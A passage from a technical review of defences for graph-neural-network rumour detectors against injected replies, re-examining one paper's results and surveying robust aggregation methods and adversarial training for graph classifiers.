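| Weibo | BiGCN | BiGCN | 0.6457 | 0.8697 | +22.40 | 0.9137 | 0.9089 | −0.48 |
| Weibo | GACL | GARD | 0.9015 | 0.9174 | +1.59 | 0.9359 | 0.9258 | −1.01 |
| Weibo | BiGCN | GARD | 0.9096 | 0.9237 | +1.41 | 0.9258 | 0.9232 | −0.26 |
| Twitter | GACL | GACL | 0.5354 | 0.8250 | +28.96 | 0.8750 | 0.8583 | −1.67 |
| Twitter | BiGCN | BiGCN | 0.7604 | 0.8833 | +12.29 | 0.8979 | 0.9021 | +0.42 |
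| Twitter | GARD | GARD | 0.6854 | 0.7708 | +8.54 | 0.8917 | 0.8792 | −1.25 |
| Twitter | GACL | BiGCN | 0.8417 | 0.8729 | +3.12 | 0.8979 | 0.8708 | −2.71 |

Accuracy under attack rose in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 16.6 percentage points, from 0.674 to 0.841. Clean accuracy fell in 16 of the comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was a drop of 1.4 points.

The text of the preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives the smallest gain as 1.59 points and the largest clean loss as 2.55, but its table contains a gain of 1.41 and a loss of 2.71. The published version has the same table and the same mistakes. Both versions also give the average clean loss as 1.38 points in the results and 1.48 in the section on limitations, and the table supports 1.38. These discrepancies don't change the overall result.

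Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers target a share $q$ of all rumours, the average benefit in points is

$$16.6\,q - 1.4\,(1-q)$$

which is positive once $q$ exceeds about 8%. A platform where attackers target fewer rumours than that would get more labels right with ordinary training, though it might still prefer the defence if the attacked rumours did the most harm.

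### What accuracy under attack counts

The attack changes only rumours, so the meaning of a score of 0.49 depends heavily on whether it also counts non-rumours. Zhang and colleagues don't say which trees they count, but the Twitter scores make it fairly clear.

Accuracy under attack on Twitter almost certainly counts the whole test set, rather than only the rumours. Accuracy on $N$ trees is always a multiple of $1/N$, and all 36 Twitter accuracies in the main results, clean and attacked, are multiples of 1/480 to four decimal places. For instance, 0.7604 is 365/480. Fewer than 5% of four-decimal values would fit by chance. If accuracy under attack counted only the rumours, which are about half of the 480 trees, it should be a multiple of roughly 1/240. Five of the 18 attacked accuracies, including 0.7604, don't fit that pattern.

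The scores therefore can't fall much below 0.5. The lowest, 0.4931 for ordinary GACL on Weibo, is close to that limit. If GACL was equally accurate on both classes before the attack, it detected only about 6% of the rumours afterwards. Even if it had detected every rumour beforehand and made all its errors on non-rumours, it detected at most about 14% afterwards.

The floor also makes the defence's effect look smaller than it is. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the share of trees that are rumours gives the net share of rumours whose labels the attack flipped from right to wrong. This assumes that the test sets have the same mix of classes as the full collections. The table shows this net share for each target, averaged over both datasets and all three surrogates.

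| Target | Rumours flipped, ordinary training | Rumours flipped, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | 66% | 9% |
| BiGCN | 42% | 10% |
| GARD | 31% | 12% |

By this measure, the defence cut the attack's success rate from about 46% to about 10%. The highest remaining success rates were about 22%, for GACL on Weibo and GARD on Twitter, both with GARD as the surrogate model.

GACL was the most vulnerable of the three with ordinary training, even though it already trains on adversarial examples. The defence helped GARD very little on Weibo because the attacks flipped only 3% and 7% of rumours even with ordinary training.

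The attack's success against ordinary detectors is also some evidence for the premise behind the defence. Fifty injected replies make up only about 6% of an average Weibo tree after the attack, so they would barely change a plain average of equally weighted, bounded values. Yet they flipped the detector's verdict on 86% of the rumours when GACL was both surrogate and target. Either that detector gives a few nodes much of the weight, or the injected replies produce extreme vectors. But the largest tree has 59,318 posts, so the average is a poor guide to the typical tree, and many of the flipped trees may have been small.

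### How much the scores vary by chance

The same detector with the same training often has different clean accuracies across its three rows, although clean accuracy doesn't depend on which surrogate the attacker uses. On Twitter, ordinary GACL has clean accuracies of 0.9000, 0.8750 and 0.9042, a spread of 14 trees out of 480. BiGCN with balanced training varies slightly more, from 0.8708 to 0.9021. Zhang and colleagues presumably retrained the detectors for each pairing or split the data differently.

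The spread of about three points is larger than any of the losses in clean accuracy, so the loss in any one row could be chance. The average loss is more reliable, because 16 of the 18 changes are in the same direction. I therefore accept that the defence lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but not that it lowers it more for GACL than for BiGCN, or the reverse.

Chance may affect the attacked scores even more. Where the attack attaches replies depends only on the tree's links, so the surrogate mainly determines when the attack stops, which may be too early. With the same replies, attacking the target directly should therefore do at least as much damage as preparing the attack on another detector.

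In four of the 12 cases where surrogate and target differ, the attack did more damage to the ordinary detector than a direct attack, which uses the target as its own surrogate. On Weibo, for example, BiGCN scored 0.6457 when the attacker used BiGCN as surrogate but 0.5646 when the attacker used GARD. The replies may have differed, since the language model doesn't write the same text every time and the attack checks each reply's similarity to the source post, possibly with the surrogate's features. The detectors may also have differed if they were retrained for each pairing. Whatever the cause, something other than the defence can apparently move these scores by eight points. Fourteen of the 18 gains are larger than that, so the overall improvement is hard to dismiss as noise, but none of the four smaller gains is much evidence on its own.

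It's also unclear how many trees the results are based on. The published paper describes a test set of 40% of the trees, but it also describes five folds that each serve once as the test set, which would make it 20%. For Twitter, these would be about 397 and 198 trees, and neither matches 480. Five runs on 96 trees each would also give multiples of 1/480. Zhang and colleagues don't report standard deviations, which would have made most of this inference unnecessary.

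### Random masks

To test whether the influence ranking matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the high- and low-influence masks with masks over random messages. They did this for two targets, with BiGCN as the surrogate model. The last column is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Dataset and target | Training | Under attack | Clean | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
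| Twitter, BiGCN | Ordinary | 0.7604 | 0.8979 | 13.8 |
| | Random masks | 0.8178 | 0.8204 | 0.3 |
| | Influence-based masks | 0.8833 | 0.9021 | 1.9 |
| Twitter, GACL | Ordinary | 0.6250 | 0.9000 | 27.5 |
| | Random masks | 0.8146 | 0.7646 | −5.0 |
| | Influence-based masks | 0.8458 | 0.8750 | 2.9 |
| Weibo, BiGCN | Ordinary | 0.6457 | 0.9137 | 26.8 |
| | Random masks | 0.8019 | 0.8427 | 4.1 |
| | Influence-based masks | 0.8697 | 0.9089 | 3.9 |
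| Weibo, GACL | Ordinary | 0.7325 | 0.8999 | 16.7 |
| | Random masks | 0.8120 | 0.8056 | −0.6 |
| | Influence-based masks | 0.8930 | 0.8999 | 0.7 |

For BiGCN on Weibo, random masks raised accuracy under attack by 15.6 points and influence-based masks raised it by 22.4, so random masks achieved about 70% of the gain without ranking by influence. The share is 86% for GACL on Twitter and about half in the other two cases. Zhang and colleagues take the higher scores with influence-based masks as evidence that balancing influence plays a crucial role in robustness, but I don't think the table supports this.

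The last column counts even more against their interpretation. Detectors trained with random masks lost almost no accuracy under attack. GACL on Twitter even scored five points higher under attack than on clean data, which suggests an error, such as swapped columns. But even if GACL's columns were swapped, the attack would have lowered accuracy by an average of only about 2.5 points with random masks, compared with 2.4 with influence-based masks. So random masks protected against the attack about as well as influence-based masks did. The influence ranking instead preserved accuracy on clean data, which fell by 7 to 14 points with random masks.

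A detector biased towards "rumour" would show the same pattern. Its clean accuracy would fall because it would mislabel more non-rumours, but it would be harder to fool because this attack is designed only to get rumours classified as non-rumours. Accuracy for each class would reveal such a bias, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. A slight bias could also account for part of the gain from influence-balanced training, though it could explain less of this gain because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

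The fall in clean accuracy is difficult to explain. Cui and Jia report that their training method, RAGCL, outperforms earlier detectors on four datasets, even though it also hides randomly chosen messages, mostly peripheral ones. This suggests that hiding some messages needn't make a detector inaccurate. Random masks should also harm the detector less than influence-based ones, because a mask over a random tenth of the messages usually leaves the source post visible, while the high-influence mask nearly always hides it.

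### Removing the contrastive loss

The published version adds an experiment that removes the contrastive loss, leaving ordinary training plus the classification terms for the masked copies. The surrogate is again BiGCN.

| Dataset and target | Clean, ordinary | Clean, no contrastive loss | Clean, full method | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, no contrastive loss | Attacked, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
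| Twitter, BiGCN | 0.8979 | 0.8896 | 0.9021 | 0.7604 | 0.8479 | 0.8833 |
| Twitter, GACL | 0.9000 | 0.8500 | 0.8750 | 0.6250 | 0.8104 | 0.8458 |
| Twitter, GARD | 0.8854 | 0.8583 | 0.8729 | 0.6417 | 0.7542 | 0.7750 |
| Weibo, BiGCN | 0.9137 | 0.8273 | 0.9089 | 0.6457 | 0.7500 | 0.8697 |
| Weibo, GACL | 0.8999 | 0.8141 | 0.8999 | 0.7325 | 0.8077 | 0.8930 |
| Weibo, GARD | 0.9258 | 0.8200 | 0.9232 | 0.9096 | 0.8274 | 0.9237 |

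On Twitter, between 71% and 84% of the gain under attack remains without the contrastive loss. This is puzzling because the contrastive loss is the part of the method that compares the two masked copies. The remaining terms' weight of only 0.00001 is even more puzzling. If that weight applied here too, changing the loss by about one part in a hundred thousand raised GACL's accuracy under attack by more than 18 points.

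The Weibo results have the same problem in reverse. Adding the masked classification terms at a weight of 0.0001 apparently lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and adding the contrastive loss at the same weight restored nearly all of that accuracy. Small changes can alter how training proceeds, but it would be surprising to see this effect in all three detectors. More likely, some other setting differed between the runs, such as the length of training or the split of the data. If so, the same could be true of the comparison between ordinary and balanced training, and part of the headline gain might not come from the masks.

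Zhang and colleagues also varied both weights from 0.0000001 to 0.1, with BiGCN as surrogate and target. They report that accuracy under attack fell at the extremes of this range, and that the weight of the contrastive loss affected this accuracy more than clean accuracy. This is consistent with the loss terms contributing to robustness, but it doesn't explain why most of the gain on Twitter remained when the contrastive loss was removed.

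In another experiment, they changed the share of messages that each mask hides:

| Share hidden | Twitter, clean | Twitter, attacked | Weibo, clean | Weibo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8750 | 0.8729 | 0.9137 | 0.7604 |
| 5% | 0.8875 | 0.8775 | 0.9068 | 0.8077 |
| 10% | 0.9021 | 0.8833 | 0.9089 | 0.8697 |
| 15% | 0.9000 | 0.8788 | 0.9068 | 0.8697 |
| 20% | 0.9000 | 0.8775 | 0.9021 | 0.8479 |
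| 25% | 0.8979 | 0.8688 | 0.8930 | 0.8425 |

The first row should probably match ordinary training, but it doesn't. BiGCN's ordinary score under attack on Weibo is 0.6457 in the main results, and the 0.7604 given here is its score on Twitter, so someone seems to have copied the wrong number. The Twitter pair doesn't match ordinary BiGCN either. If that pair were correct, a detector trained with nothing hidden would be within about a point of the best result under attack, and the masks would hardly matter on Twitter.

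On Twitter, the scores under attack differ by less than 1.5 points once at least 5% is hidden, which is well within the noise. On Weibo, hiding 10% or 15% works better than hiding 5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend 10%, but they don't mention a validation set, which is separate data for choosing such settings. If they used test set results to choose the hidden share and the loss weights, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

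### The same test on sentences

SIWCon, the earlier method for text, has better evidence for its mechanism. Zhan and colleagues averaged five training runs and attacked 600 test sentences drawn from every class, so accuracy under attack could fall well below 50%. Under the DeepWordBug attack, BERT's accuracy was 9.7% with ordinary training, 38.7% with random removal and 60.3% with influence-based removal. Under TextFooler, it was 8.33%, 22.34% and 30.67%, respectively.

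Random removal therefore provided 57% of the gain under one attack and 63% under the other, broadly similar to its share for messages. But with words it didn't reduce clean accuracy much, if at all. BERT scored 86.49% and 85.45% in the two experiments with random removal, compared with 86.12% for ordinary training. The attacks still did far more damage than after influence-based removal. DeepWordBug lowered accuracy by 48 points after random removal and by 25 after influence-based removal. The ranking therefore improved robustness for words, whereas for messages it mainly preserved clean accuracy. One possible reason is that SIWCon ranks words by the classifier's gradients, while the degree-based score doesn't depend on the classifier.

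Zhan and colleagues also measured the gap in influence between important and unimportant words. In the TextFooler experiment, the gap was 0.046 with ordinary training, 0.024 with random removal and 0.016 with influence-based removal. The method that narrowed the gap more also improved robustness more. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this gap for messages, though they could have done so with little extra work by masking each group in the test trees and recording the change in the detector's confidence. More even influence is therefore only a possible reason for their gains.

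SIWCon's comparison with random removal covers only BERT on one dataset, where the gain under DeepWordBug was the largest of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack. Across all 18, average accuracy under attack rose from 6.9% to 17.9% (the text gives 17.45%, but the table's figures average 17.85%), so most attacks still succeeded. Adversarial training alone reached 34% accuracy against the attack used in training, and adding SIWCon raised that to 41%.

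Accuracy varies noticeably even when averaged over five runs. SIWCon doesn't train on attacked sentences, so its clean accuracy should be the same whichever attack is tested afterwards. But for the LSTM on the IMDB reviews, Zhan and colleagues report 76.32% in one experiment and 78.55% in the other. Given this two-point difference between averages, the three-point spreads in the rumour experiments are not surprising.

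### Later work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the rumour results, but research on the attacks has continued. *CogniDir* (2025) says the vulnerability of comment-based fake-news detectors to malicious comments is understudied. It tests detectors with three categories of altered comments and proposes a different defence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists injected comments alongside fake shares, coordinated bot campaigns and poisoned training data. The rumour experiments cover only injected comments.

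The paper leaves some settings unspecified, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to choose them, and any of those choices could cause a replication to fail. It would therefore help to run ordinary, random-mask and influence-based training with identical settings and several seeds, and to report accuracy separately for rumours and non-rumours.

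## Other ways to limit a node's weight inside the network

In the rumour experiments, random masks gave much of the protection that influence-based masks did, so a defender may not need to rank nodes by influence. Several other methods limit how much a single node can affect the rest of a GNN. Some hide nodes at random during training, some change the weight of each link, and some replace the average over a node's neighbours with something closer to a median. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from node classification.

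### Hiding random nodes

Mishra, Piktus and colleagues (2021), in *Node Masking*, silence random nodes while a GNN trains. Each layer computes

$$h_v^{k} = f\left(h_v^{k-1},\; g\big(\{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v),\ \delta_u = 1\}\big)\right)$$

where $g$ combines the neighbours' vectors and $f$ merges the result with the node's own. The switch $\delta_u$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The program draws new switches for every pass through the training data and leaves them all on after training. A silenced node sends nothing to its neighbours, but it still receives their messages and still gets a vector.

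The purpose was to improve accuracy, not security. In a GNN with two or more layers, a node's content travels to its neighbours and back. The network can come to rely too heavily on this returned content, which silencing the node removes.

Random silencing also discourages reliance on any one neighbour. Suppose a prediction is a sum of contributions $c_i$, and each survives with probability $p$. The sum then varies between passes with variance

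$$p(1-p)\sum_i c_i^2$$

If five neighbours contribute 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and $p$ is 0.5, the variance is 0.10. If each contributes 0.2, the total is the same but the variance is 0.05. With a squared-error loss, the expected loss rises by exactly this variance, so training favours the even split. This effect applies to every node, whereas influence-balanced training never masks the middle 80% of the ranking.

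With $p$ at 0.5, Mishra and colleagues trained a graph attention network, which learns a weight for each link, on 10% of the papers in Cora. They added the other papers to the graph only after training. Masking raised the macro F1 score, which counts every class equally, from 40.7 to 51.3. With 90% of the papers for training, masking made almost no difference (86.9 without it and 86.7 with it). Masking half the nodes rarely lowered their scores, and never by much. This makes it even stranger that the rumour detectors lost clean accuracy with random masks, although the tasks differ.

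They didn't test any attacks, but other researchers have attacked a similar method called GRAND (2020), which hides the features of random nodes during training and teaches the network to give the same predictions whichever nodes are hidden. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran an adaptive attack on GRAND that changed the links around a target node in the citation network Cora ML. When the attacker could change as many links as the target already had, GRAND's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 7.3%, and an ordinary GCN's fell from 82.7% to 2.7%.

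The variance argument suggests why random hiding helped so little. Random hiding trains a network to tolerate lost contributions, but an attacker can add hostile ones. If five neighbours contribute 0.2 each, an attacker can cancel them by adding five neighbours that contribute −0.2 each, even though the original contributions are spread evenly.

### Changing what a link carries

Zhan and Pei (2020), in *I-GCN*, divide a node's effect into the part it keeps and the part it passes on. Before the trained weights and the non-linear function, node $i$'s new vector is

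$$\alpha_i \hat{A}_{ii} h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (1-\alpha_j)\, \hat{A}_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\left(-\lVert (\hat{A}h)_i - h_i \rVert_1\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is 1 if averaging a node with its neighbours would leave it unchanged, and approaches 0 as the change grows. A node that differs sharply from its neighbours therefore keeps little of its own content and takes in more of theirs. This is meant to let genuine neighbours correct a node's vector after an attack has distorted it.

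Zhan and Pei tested this against Mettack, a poisoning attack that changes links before training. When Mettack altered a quarter of the links in Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN scored 46.1% and I-GCN scored 76.4%. The Jaccard defence, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes, scored 67.8%. On the closely related Cora dataset, the Jaccard defence did slightly better than I-GCN (66.1% against 65.2%).

The formula seems poorly suited to injected nodes, because the less a node keeps, the more it passes on. With plain averages, a reply with a value of 0 under a post with a value of 0.8 would change by 0.4, so its $\alpha$ is 0.67 and it passes on 33% of its usual message. A second reply with a value of 0.8 wouldn't change, so it passes on nothing. The post then receives a message only from the reply whose value differs from its own.

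A second version of I-GCN learns a separate $\alpha$ for each node during training instead of using the formula. It scored 76.0% in the Cora-ML test, practically the same as the first version, so the rule for spotting suspicious nodes may contribute little. The second version has no trained $\alpha$ for a node that arrives after training, so it can't be used on new conversations or injected replies.

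GNNGuard weights the link itself. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, measure the similarity of two linked nodes and make the link's weight follow from it:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u \rVert\, \lVert h_v \rVert}, \qquad a_{uv} \propto \begin{cases} s_{uv} & \text{if } s_{uv} \text{ is above a threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The GNNGuard paper tests its defence against "influence targeted" attacks, in which the attacker changes links around a target's neighbours instead of the target's own. In one comparison on Cora, the attack lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%. Averaged over five GNNs and four datasets, accuracy under attack was 22.6% higher with GNNGuard than without a defence.

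GNNGuard performed very differently in two tests with injected nodes. In *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2022) prepared the TDGIA attack on a GCN and injected up to 50 nodes into Citeseer. A graph attention network's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 19.6%, while GNNGuard's fell only from 69.7% to 69.5%. Hou and colleagues used TDGIA's settings on Citeseer with 100 nodes, and GNNGuard's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 34.7%.

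The larger budget may explain much of this. How the attacker prepares can also matter a great deal, as Hou and colleagues found with changed links on Cora ML:

| Accuracy on Cora ML with up to 40% of links changed | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared on a GCN | 49.8% | 69.9% |
| Attack prepared on the model itself | 48.4% | 51.0% |

GNNGuard's lead over an undefended GCN shrinks from 20 points to less than three when the attacker takes the defence into account. An attacker who knows that the network discounts dissimilar neighbours can choose similar ones, as homophily-preserving attacks such as HAO do. The results for on-topic text against EGNNGuard are consistent with this, although that attacker didn't optimise against the defence.

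### Weights on training examples

Some methods with similar names do something different. In research on training data, an example's influence means how much it changes the parameters the network learns. A node's influence is how much it affects one prediction by a network whose parameters are already fixed.

The "influence-balanced loss" for image classification, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2021, belongs to the research on training data. It addresses datasets in which some classes have far more images than others. Apart from a weight for each class, it divides an example's loss by

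$$\lVert f(x) - y \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $f(x)$ holds the predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the vector that enters the last layer. The product measures how hard the example pulls on that layer's parameters.

With two classes and equal $h$, an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.9 has an ordinary loss of 0.105, and one at 0.6 has a loss of 0.511, nearly five times as much. Dividing each loss by its error (0.2 and 0.8) gives 0.53 and 0.64, so the difficult image no longer dominates training.

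ReNode (2021) weights a graph's labelled nodes in the loss by their position. Nodes near the border between two classes get less weight, because message passing mixes their content with that of the other class.

In rumour detection, either method would change how much a whole training tree or a labelled node counts in the loss. Neither would directly limit how much a detector relies on one message within a tree. They might help if an attacker plants mislabelled trees in the training data, but a reply injected at test time can have as much effect as before.

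### Medians and capped penalties

Changing how a node combines its neighbours' values can also limit the weight of any one neighbour. Most of the usual rules are some form of average, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. Squaring gives distant values a strong influence on the result. Minimising the sum of unsquared distances gives a median instead, and capping each distance removes the influence of values beyond the cap.

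Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, use a smooth version of the median called SoftMedian, since an exact median is awkward to train through. It first finds the median $\bar{x}$ of the neighbours' vectors in each dimension, then takes a weighted average that favours the vectors close to it:

$$\sum_v s_v x_v, \qquad s = \text{softmax}\left(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad c_v = \lVert \bar{x} - x_v \rVert$$

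Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. A very high temperature $T$ gives an ordinary mean, and a temperature close to 0 picks the single vector nearest the median.

RUNG, the method of Hou and colleagues, caps the penalty on each difference $y$ between linked nodes:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

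Once a neighbour differs by $\gamma$ or more, moving further away costs nothing extra, so it stops pulling.

Suppose a node's neighbourhood contains the values 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and an attacker adds neighbours with a value of 0. The capped estimate in the table is the value with the lowest total penalty.

| Added zeros | Mean | Median | SoftMedian, $T = 0.2$ | Capped, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
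| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

One outlier at zero lowers the mean by 0.20 and the median by only 0.05. Each further outlier moves the median again because it shifts the middle of the ordering. Hou and colleagues call this accumulating bias and use the cap to address it. The capped estimate doesn't move with two outliers. With three, half of the values are false, which is the usual breakdown point, and the capped estimate moves all the way to the attacker's value. The plain mean then has the smallest error of the four estimates.

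Geisler and colleagues tested SoftMedian on Cora ML with up to 10% of links changed and the attack prepared on an ordinary GCN. The GCN scored 64.5%, and SoftMedian within the PPRGo design scored 77.0%. PPRGo, which gathers information from a wider neighbourhood in a single step, scored 70.0% without SoftMedian, so SoftMedian accounts for a little over half of the gain. On clean data, the combination scored 82.1%, close to the GCN's 82.7%. Geisler and colleagues nonetheless warn that their defence, like most, can give a false sense of robustness.

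Under the adaptive attack that defeated GRAND, SoftMedian kept 46.7% accuracy when the attack changed as many links as the target originally had, and 8.0% when it changed one and a half times as many. Added neighbours begin to outnumber genuine ones in roughly this range, so the drop fits the pattern in the table.

RUNG kept 69.3% even at twice the original number of links, which the table wouldn't lead one to expect. The explanation probably lies in how it searches for the estimate. Each layer computes

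$$f_i^{k+1} = \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\, f_j^{k} / \sqrt{d_i d_j} \;+\; \lambda f_i^{0}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i \;+\; \lambda}, \qquad W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $f_i^0$ depends only on the node's own content and $y_{ij}$ is the difference between the two nodes' vectors, scaled by degree. The search starts from $f_i^0$. If the node in the example has a value of 0.8 itself, the zeros are 0.8 away and get no weight, so the estimate stays near 0.8 however many of them the attacker adds. If all the neighbours are too different, the formula reduces to $f_i^0$ and the node relies on its own content alone.

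Hou and colleagues also ran an injection test on Citeseer, with 100 added nodes and a degree budget of 200:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.4% | 28.1% |
| APPNP | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| GNNGuard | 73.5% | 34.7% |
| SoftMedian | 74.8% | 38.9% |
| RUNG without the cap | 75.0% | 39.2% |
| RUNG | 75.7% | 51.1% |

APPNP also mixes a node's own content back in at every layer, but in a fixed proportion. It did worse than the GCN, so preserving the original content isn't enough if hostile neighbours keep their weight. The cap adds about 12 points to RUNG.

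Still, 51.1% is well below the 67.7% that a network that ignored links scored on Citeseer in the link-attack experiments by Hou and colleagues. Added nodes couldn't have affected that network's predictions for existing nodes, so every GNN in the table would probably have done better under this attack without the graph.

The attacker's budget was also very large. If each injected node could have 200 links, as the settings suggest, the attacker could add 20,000 links, about five times as many as common versions of Citeseer contain. Many targets could then have more false neighbours than genuine ones. This 2023 result for node classification therefore comes from a severe test of message passing, but it doesn't measure how well RUNG would protect a conversation, where each injected reply adds only one link.

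*GJDNet* (2026) also combines medians with filtering. It splits node vectors into several subspaces and drops dissimilar neighbours separately in each. When a node's similarities to its neighbours are skewed to the left, the cut-off is their median. This can exclude up to half of the neighbourhood, so the method needs enough redundancy among genuine neighbours to tolerate the loss.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) instead lets a node draw on relevant nodes from elsewhere in the graph. Under the SGA attack, which changes links at test time, this method scored between 56.7% and 84.5% on four datasets. MedianGCN, which aggregates with a median, was more stable than ordinary GNNs but scored much lower than this method.

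However, SGA is a fairly weak test. It prepares its changes on a simplified surrogate, and Geisler and colleagues had already found in 2021 that it was weaker than their own attack. On a citation network of 169,000 papers, when each attack changed a quarter as many links as the target had, SGA fooled a GCN 58% of the time and theirs 92%. Retrieval might also let an attacker who can write new content influence the network through text it is likely to retrieve.

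### From a neighbourhood to a whole graph

In a graph classifier, cutting an injected reply's link does nothing about the reply's own vector in the readout.

Suppose a filter in the bridge conversation cuts every link between messages whose values differ by 0.5 or more. It cuts the links between the source post and both of its replies, because the post disputes nothing and the replies dispute it. The table shows the result with and without the filter, for two kinds of readout. A result above 0.5 means "rumour".

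| Links | Readout | No attack | Injected under message 1 | Injected under message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | Mean | 0.575 | 0.435 | 0.52 |
| All kept | Median | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Dissimilar ones cut | Mean | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Dissimilar ones cut | Median | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a mean readout, the filter worsens the result under message 3. Without the filter, message passing raises the injected reply's value to 0.45. The filter cuts that link and leaves the value at 0, so the attack now succeeds in both places. A median readout without the filter also fails in both places, because averaging has already moved the genuine values towards the middle.

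Only the filter and the median together keep the label, and a second injected reply lowers that result to 0.30. These numbers come from a tree of four messages, but they are a reason to test link filters and readouts together.

A robust way of combining neighbours may help less in large trees than in a citation network. The source post of an average Weibo tree has about 523 direct replies. Fifty injected replies would contribute under 9% of a plain average over the post and its replies, and would be too few to outnumber the genuine ones in a median. Replacing the average would therefore help mainly if the injected replies had extreme vectors.

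The methods differ in how easily they carry over to the readout:

- Random masking carries over most easily, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison with random masks already tested a version of it against message injection. The version by Mishra and colleagues would need a change, because a silenced node still has a vector that enters the readout.
- SoftMedian and the capped penalty need only a set of vectors, so they can combine all the nodes of a tree as readily as the neighbours of one node. RUNG's search would need a new starting point, since a whole graph has no content of its own to start from. Starting from the source post would favour replies that resemble it, and those that dispute a rumour often don't.
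- GNNGuard compares the two ends of a link, and the readout has no links. A designer would have to choose what to compare each message with, and the source post is again a poor choice.
- I-GCN's coefficients describe what passes between neighbours. A readout could use them as node weights, but that would be a new method with no evidence behind it yet.

*Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) proposes RS-Pool, a readout designed for robustness. It builds the graph vector from the dominant singular vector of the node vectors, roughly the direction along which they are jointly largest. In experiments with whole-graph classification, RS-Pool had higher accuracy under attack than the other readouts. The experiments also combined the readouts with SoftMedian, a median-like layer, inside the network, but did not use it as the readout itself.

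The attack in those combined tests was projected gradient descent, which adjusts an input step by step along the classifier's gradient. The tests did not include injected replies. RS-Pool chooses its direction using squared vector lengths, so a group of injected replies with long, similar vectors might be able to determine that direction. There seems to be no published test of RS-Pool, SoftMedian or RUNG on propagation trees under message injection. Such a test would need few new tools, since the detectors, the datasets and the attack already exist.

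## Training on injected content

Adversarial training prepares a GNN for attacks more directly than masking, balanced influence or median-like layers, which don't expose the model to attacks. The training program attacks the model during training and trains it to give the correct label anyway.

### A contest between attacker and defender

For a graph classifier, adversarial training tries to solve

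$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\tilde{G}_i \in \mathcal{B}(G_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is the classification loss, and $\mathcal{B}(G_i)$ contains every version of graph $G_i$ that an attacker could produce within the budget. The inner maximum finds the most damaging version of each graph. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on those versions.

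In the bridge conversation, suppose the attacker may add one reply with a value of 0. The classifier's result is 0.435 if the reply goes under message 1, 0.50 under message 2, 0.52 under message 3 and 0.49 under message 4. The inner maximum is therefore at message 1, and training changes the parameters to raise that result. Another position may then become the worst, so the program has to search again after each change.

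With four positions and one fixed reply, the search is trivial. In a real conversation it is very hard, partly because a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, whereas an attacker has to add or remove whole links and write replies in whole words. Attacking each of the 2,313 Weibo rumours with 50 new replies would also require generating 115,650 replies for a single pass through the data.

In practice, programs settle for an approximate search. The trained model is then robust, at best, to the attacks that the search can find.

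### A clean graph to memorise

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) handle discrete links by letting each possible link take any value between 0 and 1 during the search for an attack. The search follows the gradient for 20 steps, then uses the final values as probabilities for drawing real links. Their attacks add and remove links between existing nodes but do not inject new nodes.

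Gosch and colleagues also found a serious flaw in earlier evaluations of adversarial training on graphs. These evaluations used the transductive setting, in which the graph used for training already includes the test nodes, but not their labels. The attacker changes the graph only after training, so a defender could store the clean graph and use it at test time in place of the attacked one. They prove that this trick gives perfect robustness without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't teach the model to resist attacks on new data.

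Earlier methods didn't store the clean graph explicitly, but some leaked it through self-training. In self-training, a first model labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph, and a second model trains on those labels too. The second model therefore learns from the test nodes as they were before the attack. Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training, the two parts of a well-known 2019 method, separately and found that most of the method's robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made a GCN less robust.

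They therefore switched to an inductive setting, where the test nodes join the graph only after training. They also limited how much the attacker could change around each node. Earlier attacks limited only the total number of changes to the graph. On Cora-ML, a limit of 5% of the links allows 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six links, so an attacker could replace a node's entire neighbourhood. Their new attack, LR-BCD, limits the changes at each node to half the node's number of links.

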